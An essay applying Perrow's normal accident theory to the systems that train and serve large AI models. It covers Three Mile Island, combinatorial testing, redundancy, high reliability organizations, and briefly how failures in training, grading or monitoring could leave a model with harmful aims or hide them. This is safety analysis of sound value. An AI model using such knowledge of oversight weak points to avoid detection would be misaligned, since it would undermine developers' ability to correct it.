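# Normal accident theory applied to machine learning training and serving systems

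## What the theory says and what a training and serving stack is

Normal accident theory is an account from organizational sociology of why some technologies keep having serious accidents however carefully people run them. Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and set it out in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He argued that in some systems, parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and disturbances spread faster than anyone can intervene, so some combination of small faults will eventually get past the safeguards. His cases were reactors, chemical plants, ships and aircraft. The systems that train large AI models and answer users' requests also have many interdependent parts, which raises the question of whether the theory applies to them too.

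### Three Mile Island

The reactor had two loops of water. The primary loop, under high pressure, carried heat out of the core. Water in the secondary loop absorbed that heat, boiled, and drove the turbine as steam. If the secondary loop stopped, the primary loop could not shed its heat, and its pressure would rise.

The Three Mile Island accident on March 28, 1979 probably started with a leak of about a cup of water, according to Ohio University's *Book Review*, a course summary of Perrow's book. The water leaked from seals in the equipment that purifies the secondary loop and set off a false signal, which stopped two pumps. Emergency pumps came on, but their water was blocked by valves that someone had closed for maintenance two days earlier and nobody had reopened. A repair tag hung over one of the two lights that would have shown the valves were closed, and the crew took eight minutes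 to find out.

The reactor shut itself down, but radioactive decay in the fuel kept producing heat. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as it should have, and then stuck. According to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the local group Three Mile Island Alert, the valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident but stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. About 32,000 gallons of coolant, over a third of the total, escaped in the first 100 minutes. The control panel indicated that the valve was closed. The plant had added an indicator after an earlier failure, but it was a cheap one. As Perrow (1981) explains in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, it showed only whether a command had been sent to the valve, not whether the valve was actually open or closed.

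So the operators did not know they were losing coolant. They could have checked the drain pipe below the valve, but the valve had been leaking for weeks and those readings were no longer much use. No instrument measured the water level in the core. Two gauges seemed to contradict each other, because pressure in the core was low while the pressurizer, a surge tank that is normally half steam, was filling up. The operators had learned in training to fear a full pressurizer, because a shock in the water can break pipes if there is no steam to cushion it. When the emergency injection pumps began adding water, the operators reduced the flow, which deprived the core of water it needed. So many alarms were sounding that they had to turn some off. Over half the core melted. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the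 insight that saved the rest of the core.

Perrow counts four failures: the lost pumps, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading indicator. Three of them had happened before, and the crew could have handled any of the four if it had occurred by itself. If the indicator had been accurate, an operator would have had good reason to close the backup valve, and the stuck relief valve would have been a minor problem. The closed emergency valves alone caused an eight-minute delay. The damage occurred because each fault made the others harder to recognize.

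Several official bodies preferred the simpler explanation of operator error, and Perrow complained that the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island leaned that way too. The commission's report is more mixed than he allows. The commission agreed that the event would have been insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but added that this did not address the fundamental causes.

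Perrow himself reports a more awkward fact for his reading, which is that people had seen the Three Mile Island accident coming. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there cut back the same pumps for the same reason. The plant was running at about nine percent of capacity and escaped damage. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, then urged the company to warn every plant with this equipment, but the memo stayed inside the company until after Three Mile Island. An engineer at another utility had separately described the dynamics of the accident in a report that reached the regulator 16 months before it happened. Perrow answers that warnings look like warnings only afterwards. The regulator was receiving about 2,000 event reports a year, and some of the manufacturer's own experts feared that the proposed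 advice was dangerous. (It did prove dangerous when another plant followed it some months later, and the instructions were mostly reversed.) Perrow's answer explains rather well why nobody acted on the warnings, but it does less to show that nobody could have.

### Two axes and a chart

Perrow generalized from the accident with two properties, both of them matters of degree.

*Interactive complexity* is the property of having parts that affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily see or understand. Its opposite is linearity, where parts interact in the expected order and a worker can see where the sequence failed. Complex interactions come from several sources. Two parts may sit next to each other. One component may serve two subsystems and take both down when it fails, which Perrow calls a common-mode failure. Output may also loop back, as when a chemical plant uses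 waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1999 edition) illustrates closeness with the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, whose rooms interacted in a way no designer had intended after it scraped a sunken wreck near New Orleans. The gash happened to lie where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, then past a shaft seal into the hot engine room, and exploded.

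Most interactions are linear even in the systems most prone to normal accidents. The Ohio summary suggests that the share might be 90% in an accident-prone system and 99% in a safer one.

*Tight coupling* means there is little slack or time between parts, so a fault in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. In a tightly coupled process, the steps cannot be delayed, their order is fixed, only one route leads to the product, and there are few spare supplies or people. Designers therefore have to plan every buffer and backup in advance, whereas people in a loosely coupled organization can often improvise one. The reactor at Three Mile Island was tightly coupled even for a reactor, because its steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in other firms' designs.

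The two properties vary independently, and Perrow crossed them to make a chart. One example from each quarter:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Post office | University |

A dam failure is easy to understand but hard to contain. A university has many unexpected interactions, but its problems can be contained because somebody can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can retract a bad decision. The post office has little of either problem. A nuclear plant has both, and Perrow expects such systems to have accidents that better training and more safety devices will not prevent. He placed systems by judgment, with no unit of measurement for either axis, so reasonable people can disagree about where a new technology belongs.

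### Which accidents count, and what "normal" means

A *system accident* is damage caused by several failures interacting in a way that designers and operators did not anticipate. A *component failure accident* is damage caused by one failure, or a chain of failures, spreading along a foreseeable path. Component failure accidents are far more common, even in reactors. US nuclear operators filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. According to the Ohio summary, Perrow estimated that a tenth of these described accidents and that 5 to 10% of those accidents were system accidents. That comes to 15 to 30 system accidents a year.

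The distinction excludes most of the disasters people associate with the theory. In his encyclopedia entry, Perrow says that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* were not truly system accidents, because people made large, avoidable mistakes. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) says the same of Fukushima, where the utility had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. A normal accident, he writes there, is one where "everyone tries very hard to play safe" and the failures interact and cascade anyway.

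Three Mile Island, the accident on which Perrow founded his theory, fits that definition poorly if it is taken literally. Perrow concedes that the company running the plant did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He was alarmed because he believed an accident would have happened eventually even if it had, but one accident cannot establish that. Whether an event was a system accident therefore depends on investigators' judgment of what people could have anticipated, and the investigators already know what happened. This problem is at least as bad for software, because an engineer can often reproduce the fault afterwards and identify the line of code that caused it.

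"Normal" means inherent, not frequent. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," Perrow writes. In 1981 he called normal accidents "infrequent, but far from rare", but in the book he described them as uncommon or even rare. Catastrophes are rarer still because they require bad luck as well as an accident. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years with comparable potential, but none met all the other conditions for mass death.

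For policy, Perrow ranked technologies by how much catastrophe they could cause, whether through system accidents or component failures, and by how much it would cost to do without them.

- *Abandon* those with high potential for catastrophe and cheap alternatives. He put nuclear power and nuclear weapons here.
- *Restrict* those that are somewhat less dangerous or harder to replace, such as some marine transport and DNA research.
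- *Tolerate and improve* the rest, including mining, air traffic control and chemical plants.

Perrow would still keep chemical plants, although they are complex and tightly coupled, like nuclear reactors. What to do about a technology depends on the stakes and the alternatives, not just on whether it is prone to system accidents. He also thought that engineers could sometimes make a system less complex or less tightly coupled by dividing it into modules or adding slack, and that air traffic control had partly done this. In its note *Normal Accidents* (2019), the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality calls his view more pessimistic than the work on high reliability organizations, which run hazardous technology with very few serious failures.

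### How a model is trained

A large language model is a large collection of numbers called weights. A computer splits text into words and pieces of words, called tokens, and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights until those probabilities are useful. The *training stack* is the data, hardware, compilers, communication software and reward code used to make those adjustments.

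Engineers first collect text, code and often images, remove duplicates, filter out what they do not want, and run a program that cuts the text into tokens. The result is a long queue of batches. A mistake in a filter does not stop the later stages, which will train on whatever text arrives.

The batches go to the *accelerators*, which are chips built to do enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel (graphics processors are the best-known kind). A large run uses thousands of them. In the usual arrangement, groups of chips hold identical copies of the model and each group takes a share of the batch. A group computes how wrong the model's predictions were on its share, and from that a correction for every weight. The groups then exchange their corrections over the network, average them, and all apply the same update. In its simplest form the update is

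new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

where gᵢ is the correction from group i, N is the number of groups and η sets the size of the step. Real runs use more elaborate rules, but the averaging remains. It has two effects that matter later. Every group has to wait for the slowest one before the next step can begin. And if one chip returns a wrong number, the number goes into the average, and through the average into every copy of the model. With a thousand groups the average dilutes a small error a thousandfold. An enormous error gets through anyway.

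A *compiler* is a program that translates the code researchers write into instructions the chips can execute. Compilers for accelerators also merge and reorder operations extensively to save time.

*Number precision* is how many binary digits (bits) the machine uses to store each number, which determines how finely it rounds. The fp32 format uses 32 bits and keeps about seven significant decimal digits, while bf16 uses 16 bits and covers roughly the same range but keeps only two or three digits. In bf16 the next number after 1 is 1.0078125, so adding 0.001 to 1 gives 1. Engineers accept this because bf16 is faster and takes half the memory, and they keep fp32 for the steps where rounding would do harm. Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of the additions, so two correct programs can produce slightly different results from the same inputs. An engineer who finds a small discrepancy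 therefore cannot assume it is a bug.

With so many chips, something breaks often enough that engineers expect runs to be interrupted. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights and whatever else the software needs to resume from that point. When a chip fails, engineers or automatic tools replace it and go back to the last checkpoint, losing only the work done since. Any faults in the weights when the checkpoint was saved are preserved too.

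After this stage, the model is good at continuing text but not yet much of an assistant. Developers usually train it next on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a *grader* (a program or another model) scores each attempt, and the training software makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known one, or run tests for a programming task. In much of this training, the model writes out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. A setting in the reward code determines whether the grader receives the chain of thought or only the answer.

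Reinforcement learning turns the pipeline into a loop because the model learns from its own attempts. A grader that rewards the wrong thing therefore changes later attempts as well as the scores. The software that generates the attempts is often separate from the software that updates the weights. The two are supposed to compute the same probabilities from the same weights, but they use differently compiled code.

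At the end of training, staff pick a checkpoint, evaluate it, often convert its weights to a number format that uses fewer bits, and copy them to the public-facing servers.

### How a request is answered

The *serving stack* consists of the routers, servers, compiled code, token-selection code and product software that answer users' requests. When someone types a question into a chat window, the product software adds the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and perhaps descriptions of tools that the model may use. The model therefore receives much more text than the user typed.

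A router then decides where to send the request. A popular model runs in many copies, grouped in pools of servers, and the router chooses among them by load, model version, or the length of the text. Pools may use different makes of accelerator, in which case the same weights run through different compiled code. Two users who ask the same question at the same moment may therefore be using different hardware or software without being able to tell.

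A large model does not fit on one chip, so each copy is split across several. Every chip does part of the arithmetic and passes partial results to its neighbors many times for each token. The server also processes several users' requests together to keep the chips busy. For each request, it first processes the whole prompt and stores the intermediate results in a memory cache to avoid recomputing them. It then produces the answer one token at a time.

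For each position the model yields a score for every token in its vocabulary, commonly a hundred thousand or more. The token-selection code turns scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. With two candidates scoring 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%, and a temperature of 0.5 gives 88% and 12%. The code normally discards very unlikely tokens, draws one of the rest at random, adds it to the text, and starts over. A bad token early on becomes part of the input for every later one. Because the draw is random, a system with no faults can give different answers to the same question, so an engineer can learn very little from one strange reply. Anthropic's Claude models have had faults in several of these layers, namely routing, compiled code and caching.

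### Where the positions divide

People who agree on all of this still disagree about what follows, and the disagreement comes down to three questions.

It is not clear that the stack is the kind of system Perrow considered dangerous, one that is both complex and tightly coupled. A 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* says in a footnote that a faulty command in a program takes effect within microseconds, too fast for anyone to correct, but that Perrow would call programs linear because they run in a predetermined order. That would put software in the same class as dams, which are tightly coupled but linear. Perrow later listed software failures among possible additions to the class of risky systems. He also took the arrival of the year 2000, when many computers failed but the failures stayed isolated, as a sign that the world was less tightly coupled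 than many had thought.

Perrow's pessimism about a training and serving stack is justified only if the stack has failures that nobody could have found beforehand with reasonable effort and money. If tests that engineers already knew how to write would have caught most of the serious failures, the problem is a lack of effort and money, and the memo at Babcock & Wilcox is a better guide to it than the theory.

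*Alignment-critical work* is training, measurement or monitoring whose failure could leave a model with harmful aims or hide that it has them. Much of it runs on the same chips and compilers as everything else, and often the same people maintain it. A developer might still protect a small part of the stack far better than the rest. Whether a record of ordinary bugs, such as garbled answers and misrouted requests, is evidence about that part depends on how separate it really is.

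## The case that some failures are unavoidable

Arguments that some serious failures will escape any reasonable search draw on the arithmetic of testing, how organizations make decisions, the side effects of safeguards and the limits of engineering knowledge. These arguments are largely independent, so a reader can reject one and still accept the others.

### More combinations than anyone can test

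Suppose a system has 50 on/off settings. An engineer could check all 1,225 pairs of settings, but the system has 2⁵⁰ possible states, about 10¹⁵. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take almost 36 years, and each extra setting would double the time. A training or serving stack has far more than 50 settings, and many, such as batch size and text length, take more than two values. Testers will therefore see only a tiny fraction of the possible states, and pessimists expect at least one of the rest to be harmful.

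The number of possible combinations of settings doesn't by itself show that some failures are unavoidable, because it also matters how many settings have to coincide to cause a failure. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system under development, counted the conditions that triggered each failure, and compared the results with earlier studies of other software. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a fault that appeared only when the altitude adjustment was 0 meters and the flow was below 2.2 liters a minute. Any set of tests covering all pairs of settings would catch this fault, because it depends on only two conditions.

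Most failures in the systems studied were triggered by only one or two conditions. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of conditions would have caught 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated flaw needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn's group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later found that all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports needed at most six conditions, according to NIST's *Our Research Program*.

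If six is the ceiling, the arithmetic looks very different. The 50 settings contain about a billion six-way combinations (15.9 million ways to choose six settings, times 64 on/off patterns), but every test tries 15.9 million of them at once. A random test has a 1 in 64 chance of including any particular combination. After n random tests, the expected number still untried is

1.02 × 10⁹ × (63/64)ⁿ

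which falls below one at about 1,320 tests. That is a long way from 10¹⁵, and a careful choice of tests needs fewer still.

Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge limits to the method. Nobody knows the ceiling for a new kind of software in advance. Testers must group continuous quantities into classes and assume that all values in a class behave alike. The method may also work badly where the order of events matters, as on Mars Pathfinder, where a complex series of events deadlocked critical processes. On another spacecraft, Deep Space 1, testing all pairs found over 80% of two kinds of planning bug but only about half of the bugs in the planner's engine and interfaces. Distributed training involves both continuous quantities and event order.

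The evidence may also overstate how effective testing is. The medical study excluded 233 of its 342 recalls because the records did not show how many conditions were involved. Failures with many conditions are harder to diagnose, so they are probably overrepresented among the excluded recalls.

Three Mile Island falls under the ceiling, since Perrow counted four failures. But a tester would have had to list "the panel indicates a closed valve when the valve is open" as a condition, and to treat the operators' training as part of the system. Testers must identify the parameters and their values before the method can work, according to an interview in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. So I think the difficulty of writing the list is a better argument that some failures are unavoidable than the number of states, which is a weaker argument than it looks.

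### Who decides when something looks wrong

Perrow also argues that a tightly coupled process needs central control, with decisions made at the top and everyone else following the procedure, because only those at the top can see the state of the whole system in time. In a complex process, the people closest to the parts need the freedom to depart from the procedure, because they are the ones who can make sense of a strange interaction. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow doubts that an organization can do both. He found that risky systems usually erred toward central control, and he saw no clear solution short of a massive redesign that would make them less efficient.

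A training run could pose the same problem. An engineer who maintains part of the compiler may notice that some numbers are slightly off. Stopping thousands of chips on a suspicion is expensive, so the decision goes to someone who knows more about the budget than about the compiler. But if every engineer could stop or patch the run, it would be hard to tell which software had produced the model.

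*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a trade-off in which decentralizing loosens coupling but adds complexity, and centralizing does the reverse. It also gives the usual reply, that high reliability organizations centralize goals and culture while leaving decisions to the people on the spot. Pessimists answer that this arrangement decays as staff find shortcuts that work and drift away from the written procedure. When an emergency then requires close coordination, the staff have stopped practicing it.

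The same discussion limits what "inevitable" implies, because an accident that is certain in the long run may not happen while the system is in use. If the chance of a system accident is p in any year, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as n grows for any p above zero. Over ten years, that chance is 65% if p is one in ten and 1% if p is one in a thousand. Both accidents are inevitable in the long run, and a developer can't tell from Perrow's two axes which case applies.

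### Safeguards that add faults or hide them

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding more checks, the natural response to failures, can backfire. He had earlier tested rival accident theories on US nuclear weapons, and was now writing about the rush to put more guards at nuclear sites after September 11. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, explains Sagan's three reasons with examples.

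Backups can fail together because they often share a weakness. The DC-10 airliner had three redundant hydraulic lines, but they all ran through the same part of the fuselage, and one accident destroyed them all. People also relax when others are checking. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, and Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem. People who feel protected may also take more risks. Norman himself adds that dedicated workers defeat any safeguard that stops them from getting the job done.

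Some made-up numbers help to separate these effects. If three independent checks each miss 10% of faults, 0.1% of faults get past all three. If 2% of faults are of a kind that none of the checks can detect, about 2.1% get through, and a fourth check hardly helps. The extra checks are then less useful than expected, but they do harm only if they change something else, such as how carefully reviewers work. If having two colleagues makes each reviewer careless enough to miss half the faults, 12.5% get through, compared with 10% for one careful reviewer.

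There is little evidence on how often this happens. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a generic security system with more and more guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Such a simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent without showing that real organizations suffer from it.

Engineers who rely on automatic checks might become careless, but the more direct worry in a training stack is *masking*, in which another fault, a workaround or a safeguard hides a fault's symptoms. For example, software that restarts a run from the last checkpoint after every crash keeps the run going, but it can also make crashes caused by a failing chip look like routine, unrelated failures. The valve indicator that misled operators at Three Mile Island was also an added safeguard.

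Williams and Yampolskiy have a similar concern about tools that explain an AI system's behavior. They describe an experiment in which a simulated household robot explained its own failures with about 90% accuracy, which helped inexperienced users correct them. But a wrong explanation can lead the user to look for the wrong cause, and Williams and Yampolskiy consider that worse than a machine reporting only that something has broken. They still think explanations are worth adding if the operator knows to doubt them or the errors are limited.

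### Assumptions that the tests share

Perrow thought component failure accidents were preventable, but Downer (2010) argues in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that some are not. His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii on April 28, 1988. The pilots landed the plane, but one flight attendant died and 65 people were injured.

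The cause was metal fatigue, which Boeing had planned for. Straps divided the aircraft's skin into ten-inch panels, so a tear would open a small flap and release the pressure safely. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Boeing expected the worst tears to come from a broken engine blade, so it tested the design by driving two 15-inch blades into a pressurized section. It also pressurized and depressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the design life, without producing major cracks.

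But the test fuselage was new, properly bonded and dry, while the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had badly bonded joints and flew in warm, salty air. Salt water got between the metal sheets, and tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to stop. The engineers had used their theory of fatigue to decide what to test, so they didn't test the conditions under which the theory was wrong.

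Downer calls this an *epistemic accident*, one that occurs because an engineering assumption proves false even though people had good reasons to hold it. Engineers can't reproduce the whole world in a laboratory. They have to judge which variables matter, and some of those judgments will be wrong. He contrasts such accidents with Perrow's:

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
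| **More likely in** | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| **Same accident again** | Unlikely | Likely, until engineers find the cause |
| **What engineers learn** | Little | A good deal |

The last two rows make this theory less gloomy than Perrow's. Engineers revised their understanding of fatigue after Aloha, and by 2010 nothing like it had happened again. An epistemic accident is unavoidable only until someone has understood it, though that helps little if the first one is catastrophic (the worry behind the "first critical try" argument about AI alignment). Learning also takes time and continuity. Aircraft makers were slow to replace aluminum with composites because they would have lost decades of knowledge about how aluminum fails. In a later book, *Rational Accidents*, Downer treats civil aviation's reliability as something that needs explaining, because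 tests and models alone could not have established it. AI developers replace their chips, compilers and training methods much faster than airlines replace aircraft, so some of what they learn from each failure goes out of date sooner.

The Aloha accident may have been avoidable. The industry already knew that some early 737s had flaws that caused cracking, and the official investigators faulted the airline's maintenance. Downer discounts the investigators' finding because American accident reports conventionally assign blame. Boeing could also have tested a badly bonded fuselage in salt spray. Downer answers that nobody could have tested every combination of defect, climate and age, but this is the counting argument again, and the reply from combinatorial testing applies here too.

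His table also doesn't fit Three Mile Island well, though he takes it as the model of a normal accident. He thinks the same plant could run for ten thousand years without repeating it. Yet much the same sequence had begun at Davis-Besse 18 months earlier. According to *Accidents, Normal*, the designers had not conceived that pockets of steam could make the readings misleading. Both plants' designs relied on this false assumption, so the accident looks at least partly epistemic.

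### From reactors to AI

*Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"*, a 2018 paper by Maas, is an early application of Perrow's theory to AI. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Maas argued that even narrow AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are complex and opaque, they interact quickly, their designers have goals that compete with safety, and developers are racing one another. The remedies that follow include more interpretable models, less autonomy, slower interactions and less integration into important social functions. In a 2021 workshop paper, Chan drew attention to models that perform poorly on data unlike their training data.

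Williams and Yampolskiy offer an older example that comes closer to a training system. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built controllers that adjusted themselves to the equipment they ran. During long quiet periods the input carried too little information, so the controller's estimates drifted until it began to oscillate. The oscillation supplied the missing information, and the controller became stable again. A simple thermostat can't fail this way because the fault came with the ability to learn. Designers could not predict the fault because it appeared only when the controller was running real equipment.

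Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, placed AI on Perrow's chart and added two factors. *Availability* means almost anyone can obtain and run a model, unlike a reactor, so failures can start in many places. *Incompleteness* means a model works only up to some level of accuracy and may fail in a new setting. They judged the AI of the time complex but "not tightly coupled", because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected that to change and suggested keeping coupling low where it mattered, for example by asking a driver to confirm an action before a language model operated the car.

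As of 2026, Bianchi and colleagues' reason for the low rating no longer holds. Assistants routinely run code, operate other software and pass parts of a job to other models, often without a person approving each step. Developers also use models to grade other models during training, a practice Bianchi and colleagues had already noticed in some systems. AI systems are therefore more tightly coupled than they were. Still, a chain of models is not necessarily tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, because the people running it can often pause it, inspect an intermediate result or rerun a step.

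Most of this literature concerns AI in use, or the organizations that build it. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) compare AI developers with the organizations behind *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, and warn that an organization can complete every safety process and still produce a catastrophe. They also think people can still interrupt the drift toward failure, so their account concerns preventable accidents more than inevitable ones. None of these authors says much about compilers or clusters. A compiler poses a different problem from a model that nobody can interpret, because anyone on the team can read the compiler's source code.

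Some of the reasoning carries over. Incompleteness matters a great deal for a training run, though availability matters little because only a few companies can afford one. A model can give wrong answers even when the code beneath it has no bugs, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of a bug. An engineer also cannot inspect the finished weights and see that a number went wrong in the third week of training. The model's opacity therefore makes faults in the readable code beneath it harder to notice.

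Readable code can also fail without any one part being wrong. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) borrows the idea from systems safety that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. In reinforcement learning, the software that generates attempts and the software that updates the weights may each round numbers within its permitted limits and still compute different probabilities for the same token. Whether the difference matters depends on how the training method uses those probabilities, which neither specification has to mention.

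*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that every step on a path from an AI failure to a catastrophe needs its own explanation, because evidence for one step does not establish the others. Applications of Perrow's theory to a training or serving stack should meet the same standard. Pointing to thousands of chips and millions of lines of code is not enough; the explanation must identify the parts involved, how one affected another, and why nobody expected it. A chip that feeds a wrong number into the average does not meet this standard, because the update formula shows how the error spreads. A workaround for one bug that hides a second bug might meet it.

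## The case that organization and design can prevent them

Two groups of researchers rejected Perrow's conclusion. Social scientists at Berkeley found organizations that had run dangerous, complicated technology for years with very few serious failures, and tried to work out how. Systems safety engineers, most prominently Nancy Leveson at MIT, thought that Perrow and the Berkeley group had both misunderstood where accidents come from. The engineers argued that complexity and tight coupling are design choices, so no industry is bound to have accidents.

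### What the Berkeley group saw

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began studying US Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Roberts proposed, as a rough test, that an organization counts as a high reliability organization if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not.

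*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on aircraft carriers at sea as the most extreme case, with the least stable environment and the greatest tension between safety and efficiency. The work is so complicated that nobody, on or off the ship, can know every task and its place in the sequence. The crew divides it among small groups, which have to stay coordinated.

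An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, and Rochlin and colleagues expected its crew to follow the rules rigidly, but the crew's flexibility surprised them. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. At least three people share control over the setting of the arresting gear, which stops landing planes, and a senior officer oversees them. The carrier seemed to combine this freedom with central control, which Perrow doubted an organization could do.

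In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed this research into five habits. Dietterich summarized them for AI researchers in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). The table adds what each might mean for people running a large training job.

| Habit | In a high reliability organization | On a training team |
|---|---|---|
| **Preoccupation with failure** | People report every mistake and near miss, and worry when there are none | Someone investigates an odd jump in the error curve even though the run recovered |
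| **Reluctance to simplify** | Specialists with different backgrounds interpret the same event | A compiler engineer looks at the jump before everyone blames the data |
| **Sensitivity to operations** | A small group always knows the state of the whole system | A few people follow the run from data to checkpoint |
| **Commitment to resilience** | Teams practice improvising together | Staff rehearse recovering from a fault that went unnoticed for a week |
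| **Under-specified structures** | Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations | The engineer who sees strange numbers can stop the run |

Weick and Sutcliffe later called the last habit "deference to expertise".

Dietterich, writing about organizations that use AI, wanted people and machines together to have these habits, with the AI system watching for anomalies in its own behavior and in the team's. He also proposed giving the system the power to halt operations when it detected overconfidence or complacency among the staff, which is the kind of extra safeguard Sagan worried about.

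Dietterich's rule against deploying AI where the surrounding organization cannot be highly reliable is more useful. Over 15 public events, face recognition helped the South Wales police catch 234 people with outstanding warrants but produced 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms were false. Dietterich thinks a police force could tolerate that error rate if staff checked every alarm carefully. An officer with a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, cannot do that. Similarly, an alarm on a training run is useful only if somebody has time to investigate it before the run proceeds.

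### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a long series of near misses in the archives, although that history had looked like a hard case for Perrow because there had never been an accidental nuclear detonation.

On October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead triggered the alarm that ordered nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. An officer drove toward the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

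In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland. It was there to watch the base's missile-warning radar, as a backup in case the radar went silent. If the plane had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, the backup itself could have caused a false warning, because the loss of the radar would have looked very much like the start of a Soviet attack.

Sagan concluded that the evidence favored Perrow. He also thought that people with careers and reputations to protect had reasons to play down near misses, so the organization learned less from them than high reliability theory would predict. But Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the same near misses could show either how lucky everyone was or how well the defenses worked.

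The absence of accidental nuclear detonations also does not settle whether organization and design can prevent accidents. Assuming a constant annual chance of detonation, sixty years without one would be surprising (less than 5% likely) only if that chance were above about 5%, which is far too high for nuclear weapons. For three accident-free years at a developer to be equally surprising, the annual chance of an accident would have to be above about 63%. Near misses are more informative, but only if someone notices them, and a fault that changes a model's training without raising an alarm may leave a careful organization nothing to study.

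### Which conditions an AI developer meets

Leveson and colleagues doubt that the habits explain the good records. The Berkeley group picked organizations that were already safe, so its studies cannot show that their practices made them safe. Those organizations also had unusual advantages. La Porte and Paula Consolini had written that people in them had "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations" and relatively stable technology. Air traffic control had barely changed in 30 years, and aircraft carriers had adopted only a few major innovations in nearly 75 years, such as jets and the angled deck.

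No leading AI developer has *stable technology* in this sense. Nobody understands what a model will learn from slightly wrong updates to its weights as well as a compiler team may understand its own code. When the chips or the training method change, some of the team's experience no longer applies.

*Spare staff* are easier to get, at least for a rich company, but they may not have time to think, and a hurried second reviewer is not much of a safeguard. *Unsafe at any AUC* finds permanent rush work and a culture of "no bad news", among other preconditions for disaster, throughout the information technology sector. Some evidence suggests that rushing gains less than managers expect. When Leveson's group modeled NASA's program to return people to the Moon, trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because of the extra rework, and greatly harmed safety. This result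 is only suggestive for AI, because it comes from a simulation of a spacecraft program.

Developers get frequent practice with certain faults. Restarting a large run after chips fail becomes routine, much as landing planes is on an aircraft carrier. But these faults are easy to notice, and staff get little practice with silent errors unless someone plants them on purpose.

The carriers also had the advantage of operating in peacetime when the Berkeley group observed them. Their main goal was to launch and recover aircraft safely, and a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without much consequence. A developer racing its competitors is closer to a carrier at war, when stopping for safety has greater consequences.

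Leveson and colleagues also explain well why a junior sailor can safely have so much authority. The sailor can only decide to abort a landing, which is almost always safe because there is little other traffic around. At a busy airport, aborting a landing can put a plane in the path of another one taking off. This suggests a partial answer to who should decide during a training run. Any engineer should be allowed to stop the run, because stopping it costs money but seldom endangers anyone. Not every engineer should be allowed to patch it. Serving is more like the busy airport, because turning off one pool of servers sends its traffic to the others, which may not be able to handle it.

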